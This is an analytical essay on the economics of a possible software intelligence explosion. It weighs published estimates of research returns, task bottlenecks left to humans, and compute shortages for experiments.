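Because *A* measures efficiency, the number of AI researchers explodes in this model, not their intelligence. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also do research to make itself more intelligent.

More researchers, human or AI, can't always make up for a lack of ability. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) remark that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little effect on the world. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that under the standard model, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In his own model, an intelligence explosion requires both the share of research tasks that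 AI can do and its efficiency at them to grow fast enough.

The equation also has no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. A λ below one makes each additional researcher less useful, but with enough of them the model still produces any amount of progress in five minutes. In reality, experiments take time and some discoveries have to come before others. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, compares research with manufacturing. A factory with twice the inputs can make at least twice as many goods by repeating the same process, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work mostly wastes its time. Millions of AI researchers would need some way to divide up the work and combine the results, which the standard models assume they have.

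This model also leaves out chips for experiments, the time needed to train an AI system, and tasks only people can do. An *r* above one is therefore necessary for self-sustaining acceleration in the model, but not sufficient for it in an AI company.

### Estimating the returns

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI does all the research by assuming that human researchers face the same diminishing returns as AI would. If research effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates, *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. In a rough example from Eth and Davidson, the typical family of computer algorithms improved by 28% a year over several decades, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, which makes *r* about 4.

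Several groups have made estimates for AI and related fields. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho included computer chess in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). Ho and Whitfill measured research effort on computer vision and language models by the number of published papers. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, starts from an estimate for computer vision and adjusts it for a future in which AI does the research. Tadepalli divides an average of four estimates of efficiency progress by the growth of staff at leading AI companies.

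| Source | Field | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | AI software, mainly the cost of running models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software after full automation | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
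| Eth and Davidson | AI software | None given | 1–4 |

Most of the central estimates are above one, but they are less independent than they look, because several rely on the same studies by Epoch AI. They also depend heavily on judgement, as Davidson and Houlden's estimate shows. They begin with 1.4, from Epoch AI's analysis of computer vision. They double it because more efficient training also produces more capable models, and raise it by another 45% for improvements made after the main training run, which brings it to about 4. They then lower it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers could no longer find easy improvements by moving to new scales of hardware. They subtract another 0.5 because some easy discoveries will already have been made by 2030, leaving 1.2. Each step is reasonable, but slightly more cautious choices at one or two steps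 would put the result below one.

Research effort is hard to count. Language models use residual connections, a way of wiring deep networks that owes a lot to computer vision research, so counting only papers on language misses relevant work. Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring effort by OpenAI's staff and compute, but that leaves out whatever OpenAI learned from university research. University research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI, so including it would make *r* higher.

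A fixed stock of chips pushes *r* down, perhaps by a lot. Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two-thirds of research input comes from compute and one-third from labour. If only labour grew, they would divide all their estimates of *r* by three, which would put every estimate below one. Eth and Davidson make a smaller adjustment, lowering their range from 1–4 to 0.5–2. So the case for an *r* above one is fairly good for AI research with a growing supply of chips, as it has had so far, but much weaker for the software loop alone.

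### How fast efficiency is improving

The growth rate of efficiency is even less certain than the growth rate of effort. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho guesses that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, and thinks there is an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Estimates vary widely even within one study, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Ho and colleagues published in December 2025. Its main method gives the sixfold figure, a simpler regression gives twentyfold, and direct comparisons between models give a central estimate of tenfold, with individual results from twofold to 400-fold.

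These differences affect *r*. Tadepalli estimates that research staff at leading companies grow about 2.4-fold a year. Simply dividing growth rates gives an *r* of about 1.3 if efficiency improves threefold a year, 2.1 if it improves sixfold and 2.7 if it improves tenfold. In his model, knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether a software intelligence explosion happens, while knowing everything else would remove only 24%.

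One reason for the disagreement is a lack of data. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so researchers fit trend lines to a handful of models. Ho notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute, which works out to an absurd 244-millionfold improvement a year. More elaborate statistical methods avoid such results but need stronger assumptions. For example, one of Ho's own papers assumed that every company has equally good software at any given time. According to Whitfill's critique, the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than that paper's estimate.

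Another reason is that the studies measure different things. Some of the measured gains come from better data, including data that larger models produce. DistilBERT, a small language model that learned by imitating a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's abilities and needed only 3% of the compute. But the 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, which had to exist first. This kind of progress reduces the compute needed for existing abilities without necessarily helping anyone build the first model with a new one.

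The most serious problem for estimates of *r* is that some improvements work better at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training old and new designs of language model. At 10¹⁵ operations, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than the older LSTM design. At 3 × 10¹⁶ operations it needed 26 times less, and a simple extrapolation to 10²³ operations puts the advantage at over 20,000-fold. So a large part of what looks like steady discovery may come from a few old ideas that help more as companies build larger clusters. With a fixed stock of chips, that source of progress would run out.

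Tadepalli says their results show that the improvements that work equally well at every scale added up to only 2.6-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 9% a year. If a software loop could make only that much progress, *r* would be about 0.1 and the loop would die out almost at once. That estimate is too pessimistic, because the experiments were tiny compared with real training runs and didn't measure gains from better data or later stages of training. Ho thinks faster measured progress makes a software intelligence explosion more likely, but dependence on scale makes it less likely. On balance, he came to think it less likely than before, though still possible.

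### How large and how fast

Davidson and Houlden use the same kind of model to simulate what would happen after full automation. They assume that a company replaces each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast, while its stock of chips stays the same. The time that efficiency takes to double then changes according to

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1)),

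where *p* is the number of times the pace doubles when the number of researchers doubles. Their median for *p* is 0.3, lower than λ in the earlier example because the researchers have to share a fixed amount of compute. They also make *r* fall by an equal amount with each doubling, until it reaches zero at the limit of what software can achieve.

They run the simulation many times with values drawn from wide ranges. The most important are the initial speed-up from automation (between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8), *r* (0.4 to 3.6) and the distance to the limit (6 to 16 powers of ten).

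| AI progress at the recent pace | Chance of fitting it into one year | Chance of fitting it into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

Davidson and Houlden measure gains in years of total AI progress, half of which they attribute to software and half to compute. Three years of progress from software alone therefore requires six years' worth of software improvements. They think fitting 30 years of progress into one would take either implausibly large efficiency gains or a fundamentally new approach to AI.

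These results depend heavily on the initial speed-up. Even if *r* were exactly one, so that the pace never rose again after that speed-up, one year at the median estimate would bring eight years of software progress, or four years of total progress. But the evidence for the speed-up is thin. It includes a survey of only five researchers, interviews from the *AI 2027* project and the same economic model that the simulation uses. Davidson and Houlden also acknowledge that weaker AI systems will probably have made many of the easy improvements before full automation.

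How much more efficient AI can become before reaching a limit is even more speculative. They estimate that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations and assume that training the first fully automated AI researcher takes about 10²⁸, so AI could become ten thousand times more efficient just by matching human learning. They add another 4 to 10 powers of ten for better data and for learning methods that a brain cannot use. By comparison, the largest improvement they found in Epoch AI's data was a hundredfold, for matching GPT-2. They say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

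AI software could improve quickly even if progress were slowing. Eth and Davidson calculate that if *r* were about 0.7 and the first doubling took a month, the software would improve about thirtyfold in just under a year.

### Are ideas getting too hard to find?

Nicholas Bloom and three other economists made the best-known case for diminishing returns in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had four decades earlier, in the early 1970s. This is good evidence that β is greater than zero, but it doesn't show that *r* is below one. Over those four decades, the number of researchers doubled only about four times, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times. Davidson estimates that *r* is about 7 over the whole history of computer hardware and about 5 for AI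 chips since 2006, though Eth and Davidson say these estimates may be somewhat too high.

The objection is stronger for other kinds of research. Davidson and Houlden accept that returns diminish faster in most fields than they have in software, and that software may become more like those fields as it matures. But the workforce in Bloom's data grew slowly. Chan and colleagues point out that the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold, whereas after full automation, efficiency gains at today's pace would multiply the AI workforce by that much within months or years.

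In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that sustained acceleration is an extraordinary claim, and that Chalmers and its other defenders have not given enough evidence for it. His reasons for doubt include the rising difficulty of research, bottlenecks, physical limits and the modest gains in performance that exponential growth in computing power has brought. Estimates of *r* are the kind of evidence that was missing, but they are too uncertain to settle the matter. Still, a much shorter period of acceleration than a singularity would require could fit several years of progress into one.

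In a 2018 post on Princeton CITP's blog, computer scientist Ed Felten made a more precise argument for modest gains. For more than thirty years, chess programs' ratings rose in almost a straight line, even though computing power and algorithm performance grew exponentially. Designing machines might work the same way. If intelligence improves at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, then after time *T* it has grown roughly like *T* log *T*, which is barely faster than a straight line.

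The chess example depends on the scale, however, because Elo chess ratings are logarithmic. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one and an 800-point lead means odds of a hundred to one, so a linear rise in Elo is exponential growth in the odds of winning.

Logarithmic returns can also coexist with an *r* above one. Eth and Davidson suggest that if research problems vary enormously in difficulty, the number that researchers solve will grow with the logarithm of their effort. But each solution improves software by some percentage, and these improvements compound. If every tenfold increase in effort yields 50 more solutions, and each improves efficiency by 10%, then ten times the effort raises efficiency more than a hundredfold, and *r* is about 2. With only ten more solutions, *r* would be about 0.4. Felten's conclusion could still be correct, but it doesn't follow from logarithmic returns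 alone. Chess gives the sceptics some support, since its *r* of 0.83 is the lowest in the table.

### The argument from evolution

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky uses human evolution to argue that the returns are high. He reasons that natural selection worked on our ancestors at a roughly steady rate and that producing human intelligence did not take exponentially more selection, so improving a mind can't have become drastically harder on the way from apes to humans. Evolution also lacked a feedback loop, because cleverer apes did not make natural selection any better at designing brains, whereas cleverer AI systems would improve AI research.

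This argument gives an implausibly high estimate of *r*. Animals have had brains for more than 500 million years, and our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees about six million years ago. If intelligence only doubled in that last 1% or so of the time, *r* would be about 70, ten times the estimate for computer hardware. Hanson's explanation, that culture let humans accumulate discoveries, accounts for much of the difference between humans and chimpanzees without such extreme returns to better brains. The argument is also subject to a selection effect, because only an intelligent species can ask how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. Humans would therefore find that it had evolved in their own past even if that had been very unlikely.

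The argument works better against the idea that returns must collapse near the human level. Eth and Davidson write that humans are presumably just the first animals on Earth intelligent enough for science, not the most intelligent ones possible. If so, the limits of software would be far off, and *r*, if it started above one, could stay there for some time after AI had matched human researchers.

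## How far the tasks left to humans limit the speed-up

The calculations so far assume that AI does all the research. Suppose instead that people still do the steps that now take up a tenth of a project's time. If the steps have to follow one another, even infinitely fast AI would make the project only ten times faster. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

Economists call a similar limit the Baumol effect. In 1967, William Baumol observed that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while those that improve slowly, such as many services, take up a growing share. The slow industries then hold back overall growth. Aghion, Jones and Jones apply this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* and argue that growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". They point out that computers have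 become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, yet economic growth has not sped up.

### How far one task can make up for another

The strength of the Baumol effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input replaces another. Suppose research consists of two tasks, choosing ideas and testing them. If σ is zero, no amount of testing makes up for bad choices. If σ is higher, a company that can run tests with very little effort can try a hundred mediocre ideas instead of picking one good one. Once σ reaches one, unlimited output at some tasks is enough for unlimited output overall.

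Aghion and colleagues find that with σ below one, a single step up in automation raises the amount of research but usually leaves its long-run growth rate unchanged, because human researchers soon become the scarce input again. With σ equal to one, the same step raises the growth rate permanently. With σ above one, growth would explode without any automation, which is one reason they treat a value below one as the natural case. Even with σ below one, though, a fixed number of people can sustain exponential growth in research effort if AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, because the people concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks.

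### The ceiling on research

Tadepalli builds his model of AI research on this work. He calls the share of research tasks that AI can do "capability", or α, and the output per unit of compute on those tasks "efficiency". These definitions differ from everyday usage, since an AI that gets better at a task it could already do counts as more efficient, not more capable.

Let *L* be the number of human researchers and *X* the amount of AI labour, measured in human researchers. If a company divides both among the tasks in the best way, the amount of research is

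*R* = [α^(1/σ) *X*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) *L*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

This holds as long as each automated task gets more labour than each human one. If AI can do so many tasks that its labour becomes too thin, people return to some of them and *R* is simply *L* + *X*. Because σ is below one, the exponent on *X* is negative, so the first term vanishes as AI labour becomes unlimited. What remains is a ceiling:

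*R* = *L*(1−α)^(−1/(1−σ)).

The table shows how many times more research the same people could do at this ceiling than without AI.

| Share of tasks AI can do | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.61 | σ = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 6 | 59 |
| 90% | 10 | 27 | 370 | 760,000 |
| 99% | 100 | 720 | 130,000 | 580 billion |

When σ is zero and AI does 90% of the tasks, the gain is tenfold, as in Amdahl's law, because all the researchers move to the remaining tenth of the tasks and each of those gets ten times as much human work. When σ is 0.61, Tadepalli's value, abundant AI work also makes up for some of the missing human work, and the gain is about 370-fold. So people who agree about which tasks AI will be able to do can still differ widely on how much the remaining tasks limit the speed-up.

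Nobody has estimated σ for AI research. Tadepalli takes 0.61 from *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of automation in the whole economy. Such models base σ on how easily machines have replaced workers in general, and GATE's documentation describes its treatment of how human and AI labour combine as "quite simplified". GATE keeps σ constant, though the real value will probably change. That is a serious weakness on the right-hand side of the table, where the mix of human and AI work becomes extremely lopsided. Even if a hundred mediocre experiments could replace one good idea, a hundred million might not replace a research programme.

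A company would also need a very large AI workforce to get near the ceiling. With α at 90% and σ at 0.61, AI labour equal to a hundred times the human staff gives about 68 times as much research, and a thousand times the staff gives about 200 times as much. Progress also speeds up by less than research increases. If λ is 0.6, as in the earlier examples, ten times as much research makes progress only four times as fast, and 370 times as much makes it about 35 times as fast.

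### Why capability and efficiency must both improve

If efficiency keeps rising but AI never gets past 90% of the tasks, research approaches the ceiling and stops growing. Progress then slows down, however many AI researchers the company can run, because each new improvement is harder to find than the last.

If AI learns to do one task after another but never becomes cheaper to run, a company with 1,000 human researchers and enough chips for the equivalent of 10,000 more can never have more than 11,000 researchers' worth of labour. Each newly automated task leaves fewer chips for the others. Growth slows in this case too, as it would in Jones's equation with a fixed population of human researchers.

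Neither kind of improvement can replace the other, and the slower one determines whether progress keeps accelerating. Tadepalli defines a rate of return for each:

efficiency returns = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share shrinks ÷ [(1−σ) × growth rate of research effort]

Efficiency returns are the *r* of the previous section, applied to the cost of running AI. Capability returns are the number of times the ceiling doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In his model, a software intelligence explosion happens if and only if both are above one. The share of tasks that only humans can do never has to reach zero, but it has to keep shrinking fast enough.

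### From task lengths to a share of research

Nobody has a complete list of the tasks in AI research, so Tadepalli infers α from METR's time horizons. He assumes that a task's difficulty is the time an expert needs to do it, and that an AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. For *T* above four hours, he also assumes that the share of research time spent on tasks longer than *T* is proportional to *T*^(−*k*), a Pareto tail.

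His estimate of *k* is 1.31, based on 96 tasks on which METR timed people. At that value, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. But only 15 of those tasks took people more than four hours, and none took more than 18.5. Starting the tail at one hour instead gives a *k* of 0.52, so each doubling automates only 30% of the remaining work. Data on real programming jobs from open-source developers give a *k* of 1.87, so each doubling automates 73%.

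Time horizons have also grown partly because companies trained models with more compute, and compute would stop growing in a software explosion. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software. At that rate, software progress alone would cut the share of research that only humans can do by more than two-thirds every year.

He bases his measure of efficiency mostly on a graduate-level science test. The compute needed to reach a fixed score on it has fallen about 3.2-fold a year for models that anyone can download. Estimates based on training lower his average to 2.5-fold a year. He then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each value from a range that reflects its uncertainty.

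| | Central estimate | Median of simulations | 95% interval | Share above one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| The lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations. Only the efficiency condition failed in 37%, only the capability condition failed in 7%, and both failed in the remaining 7%. Efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80% of the simulations.

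The 49% is the share of simulations in which both numbers exceeded one, not the probability of an intelligence explosion. It depends on the ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published estimates, and he writes that such noisy data could not support a precise probability even if the model were literally true. The model also leaves out compute for experiments, which could make an explosion harder. AI with better judgement than any human could transform research and make an explosion easier, but the model only allows AI to become more efficient at tasks that humans already do.

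The finding that efficiency is the likelier obstacle is more robust, because it depends only on which of the two numbers is smaller. It is also fairly robust to uncertainty about σ. If σ were zero, the central estimate of capability returns would fall from 3.45 to about 1.35, which is still above one. So σ matters a great deal for how much research a company can do when AI handles 90% of the tasks, but less for whether the process eventually accelerates. In the simulations, learning σ exactly would remove only 2% of the uncertainty about an explosion. But if σ were zero and *k* were 0.52, capability returns would be only about 0.5, well below one.

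The weakest step is probably using task length to measure difficulty. Deciding whether to abandon a project may take an experienced researcher an hour, but the agents in the shadow evaluations were bad at it. METR's tasks include little work of this kind. METR rates each task on sixteen features that make real work messy, such as unclear goals. The average task has about three of them, and none has more than eight.

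Anthropic figures reported by Chan and colleagues allow a rough check. The share of the company's R&D work that AI did not complete largely on its own fell from 99% to 74% in five months. At that pace, and with Tadepalli's other central values, capability returns are about 1, not 3.45. The figures cover one company over a short period, and it may hand over less work than AI can do. The remaining share also tends to shrink slowly at first, since the automated share starts near zero. Still, the figures suggest that whether capability returns are large enough may be a closer call than the task lengths imply.

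### The case for lasting bottlenecks

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, make the most detailed case that the tasks left to humans will limit the speed-up. They call such tasks "weak links", because total output can be no larger than the output of the scarcest task, and they set σ at 0.3. In their model of the whole economy, output would rise by less than 1% if machines became infinitely productive at everything software does today, which is about 2% of the American economy. It would rise by less than a fifth if AI became infinitely productive at all mental work, which they put at a third of the economy.

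These gains are much smaller than those in Tadepalli's model, and σ is only part of the reason. In Jones and Tonetti's exercise, the gain from making a share *s* of the work free is (1/(1−*s*))^(σ/(1−σ)). When *s* is 90% and σ is 0.3, that is 2.7-fold, whereas Tadepalli's ceiling is 27-fold. The tenfold difference arises because Jones and Tonetti add nobody to the remaining work, while Tadepalli moves all the researchers to the tasks that AI can't do. A programmer can't quickly become an electrician, but at an AI company many of the people who used to write code can help choose and interpret experiments. They may not all be good at it, so the true figure for AI research could lie between the two.

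Jones and Tonetti also simulate what happens as automation spreads, including to research. If automation continues at the pace of American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Even in this extreme case, growth takes decades to explode, because the last tasks to be automated hold it back.

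*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) extends the argument to research. Computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, describes what these weak links look like in practice. Lambert expects AI to become central to building AI, but expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential. One reason is that agents are good at improving a single number, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. He writes that when a company refines a model after its main training run, over 90% of the challenge is gaining the last 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things.

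His other main reason is that extra agents become less and less useful. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, and some people can manage 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Agents that run on similar models also tend to produce similar ideas. He thinks progress ultimately depends on the intuition of a few top researchers and on the time that experiments take. He adds that company leaders will always have to decide who gets the compute, though he considers this a minor friction.

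The limit on how many agents a person can direct is probably the least durable of these, since agents can also direct one another. But the agents chose experiments poorly in the shadow evaluations, which supports Lambert's point about intuition.

### Whether the remainder keeps shrinking

The usual reply is that today's bottlenecks may not remain bottlenecks. Writing code was the main human task in AI research until recently, and AI now does most of it. Jones and Tonetti's own historical analysis supports this reply. They estimate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task, American business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. This suggests that bottlenecks did limit growth, and that growth came largely from removing them one after another. The estimate is shaky, because they asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken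 over and when. It also falls to 57% if σ is 0.1.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that innovation in Jones and Tonetti's model improves all tasks at once, whereas companies have a strong incentive to concentrate on whatever is holding them back. The model also doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so it can't represent AI that improves itself. Coey concedes that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model with them.

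*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models how research in different fields feeds back into AI. In the model, growth becomes infinite within six years when AI does all software research and only 5% of the research in other fields. Bottlenecks don't change this result if AI takes over tasks fast enough, but the dispute is about whether it will. Chan and colleagues, who rely on this result, say there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow progress.

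If some research tasks always need people, acceleration must eventually end, but a large speed-up could come first. Suppose 3% of tasks always need people. If σ is zero, unlimited AI labour could still increase research 33-fold, and with λ at 0.6 progress would initially be about eight times as fast. If σ is 0.61, research could increase about 8,000-fold, and with the same λ progress could be over 200 times as fast.

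## Whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop the process

An AI that could do every research task would still need chips to test its ideas. No theory reliably predicts whether a change to a model's design or training will help, so researchers train models with and without the change and compare them. Even improvements that work separately can help less than expected when combined. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested several well-known improvements on small language models. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold saving in compute, but the combined improvements achieved only 7.9-fold.

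Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and 100,000 chips for experiments, or 100 for each researcher. If a million AI researchers shared those chips, each could run a 100-chip experiment for one day in every 1,000 and would spend most of its time waiting for chips. The AI researchers would also need chips to run on. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 report from OpenAI that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

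### The ceiling on speed

Economists describe this kind of shortage with a production function:

*Y* = (*aK*^ρ + (1−*a*)*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here *K* is compute for experiments, *L* is research labour by humans or AI, and *Y* is the pace of software progress. All three equal 1 today. The weight *a* is compute's share of the research input today, and ρ sets how easily labour and compute can replace each other, with σ = 1/(1−ρ). This σ can differ from the one for human and AI tasks in the previous section.

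In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson gives an example in which compute stays at 1, *a* is 0.5 and ρ is −0.2. As labour grows without limit, *L*^(−0.2) shrinks to zero, which leaves *Y* = 0.5^(−5) = 32. Progress can therefore be at most 32 times as fast as today, however many AI researchers the company runs and however capable they are.

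The table shows how the pace changes with ρ when *a* is 0.5.

| ρ | σ | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with a million times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 32 | 1,000 | None |

According to Davidson, economists' estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15. Oberfield and Raval's well-known estimate of σ for American manufacturing is 0.7, which implies a ceiling of about 6. Davidson thinks ρ for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0.

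The ceiling also depends on *a*, which Davidson assumes to be 0.5. If compute supplies two-thirds of the research input, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, the ceiling at a ρ of −0.2 drops from 32 to under 8.

### Evidence from AI companies' spending

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first estimate of how easily labour replaces compute in AI research. They collected 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Staff numbers came from the data company PitchBook and training compute figures from Epoch AI. They based wages on financial statements, job advertisements and salary websites, and the price of compute on chip rental rates.

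Over those years, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers. A company that can easily use compute in place of researchers should respond by buying a lot more compute for each of them. In the model,

ln(*K*/*L*) = constant + σ ln(wage / price of compute),

so σ is the percentage by which compute per researcher rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu estimated it at 2.58, which means that labour and compute replace each other easily.

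They then replaced raw compute, *K*, with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, calculated by dividing its research compute by its training compute. With this measure, the estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

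Both answers rest on the same facts. Companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute while raw compute was getting cheaper, which suggests that they were using it in place of people. But training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper, so each near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher. If companies spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments even as these became more expensive, they probably couldn't replace them with more researchers.

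Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The exact fraction would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but it may well have changed. The assumption also holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the data are poor evidence about the effect of changing that number.

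The estimate for raw compute is also less robust than Whitfill and Wu suggest. It fell to 1.49 when they used only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89, below one, when they calculated compute prices differently. The estimate for near-frontier experiments stayed near or below zero in every check.

They do offer one reason to doubt the raw-compute version. If it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the regression shouldn't have changed the result, but it did. But they calculated research compute from training compute, so any errors in the training figures appear on both sides of the equation, which could also explain the change. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

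### What a low σ rules out

Whitfill and Wu insert the production function into Jones's equation for research. In the notation of the earlier sections, it becomes

d*A*/d*t* = δ *F*^λ *A*^(1−β),

where *F* is the research effort that labour and compute produce together. With a fixed stock of chips and AI that can fully replace human researchers, the condition for explosive growth depends on σ.

| σ | Condition for explosive growth |
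|---|---|
| Above one | *r* > 1 |
| Exactly one | (1−*a*) × *r* > 1 |
| Below one | β < 0 |

When σ is above one, the condition is the same as if compute for experiments didn't matter. When σ is exactly one and compute supplies two-thirds of the research input, *r* must exceed three.

When σ is below one, *F* can't rise above its ceiling, so research effort is practically constant once AI labour is abundant. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(−β). That rate rises with *A* only if β is negative, which means that each discovery makes the next one easier. If β were negative, a fixed team of human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, because their research effort is constant too. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, and the long record of research fields that needed more and more people to keep up their pace supports their view.

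However, they are writing about growth that accelerates without limit. A σ below one still allows several years of progress in one year. Suppose efficiency now improves sixfold a year, β is 0.5, and AI immediately raises the pace of research to the 32-fold ceiling. Progress would then slow as ideas got harder to find, but efficiency would still rise about 880-fold in the first year, which is nearly four years' worth of progress at today's rate. With the 5.7-fold ceiling that manufacturing suggests, the first year would bring about two years' worth.

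### Must experiments grow with the largest training runs?

If researchers can keep learning from experiments at a fixed level of capability, compute for experiments need not be a bottleneck. Doubling algorithmic efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many of these experiments and twice as many AI researchers. Research effort then doubles whatever σ is, and the condition for an explosion is again that *r* exceeds one.

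If only near-frontier experiments are useful, better algorithms don't help in this way. Chan and colleagues note that better algorithms make these experiments and the largest training runs more efficient in the same proportion, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays fixed. Whether the shortage stops the process then depends entirely on σ.

The best evidence comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), which lists 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute used in the papers that introduced them. About half would have been possible with only the compute used to train GPT-2, or with only eight H100 chips. A quarter used a negligible number of operations because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, so researchers could check them without training a whole model.

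The compute used in experiments for the other innovations grew about 2.5-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues report that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, so these experiments became larger but shrank relative to the largest training runs. This is good evidence that researchers can start developing new ideas without near-frontier experiments. It is weaker evidence about how much compute is needed to adopt those ideas, because the papers leave out failed attempts and often the later full-scale tests, which may use much more compute.

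### Ways around the shortage

Davidson also thinks smaller experiments could be enough. Over the previous decade, training runs grew much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments. If these were essential, he argues, algorithmic progress should have slowed. Barnett's figures support him, but the number of researchers was also growing, and some of the measured progress may have come from the increasing scale of training runs.

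A one-time improvement in learning from small experiments would also not be enough for an unlimited explosion. In Whitfill and Wu's model, researchers who could learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the size could run a thousand times as many, but the condition for explosive growth would stay the same. It would change only if AI kept getting better at predicting large-scale results from small experiments.

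Another way to save compute is to choose experiments better and stop the unpromising ones early. Davidson points out that economists' estimates of ρ measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. The survey is small, but it is plausible that better researchers would speed up progress. The gain from choosing experiments better is limited, though. If researchers learn nothing from nine out of ten experiments, perfect choices would make the same chips ten times as productive, and after that a shortage of compute would limit progress again.

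Today's agents are far from that limit. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but they ran out of good ideas before they ran out of compute, and their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending on model use and chips. Returns to spending on human labour diminished much more slowly.

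More efficient code would let the same chips run more experiments, and AI is already good at writing it. But code that already reaches half of a chip's maximum speed can become at most twice as fast. Better learning algorithms have more room to improve, but how much they help depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the most advanced models.

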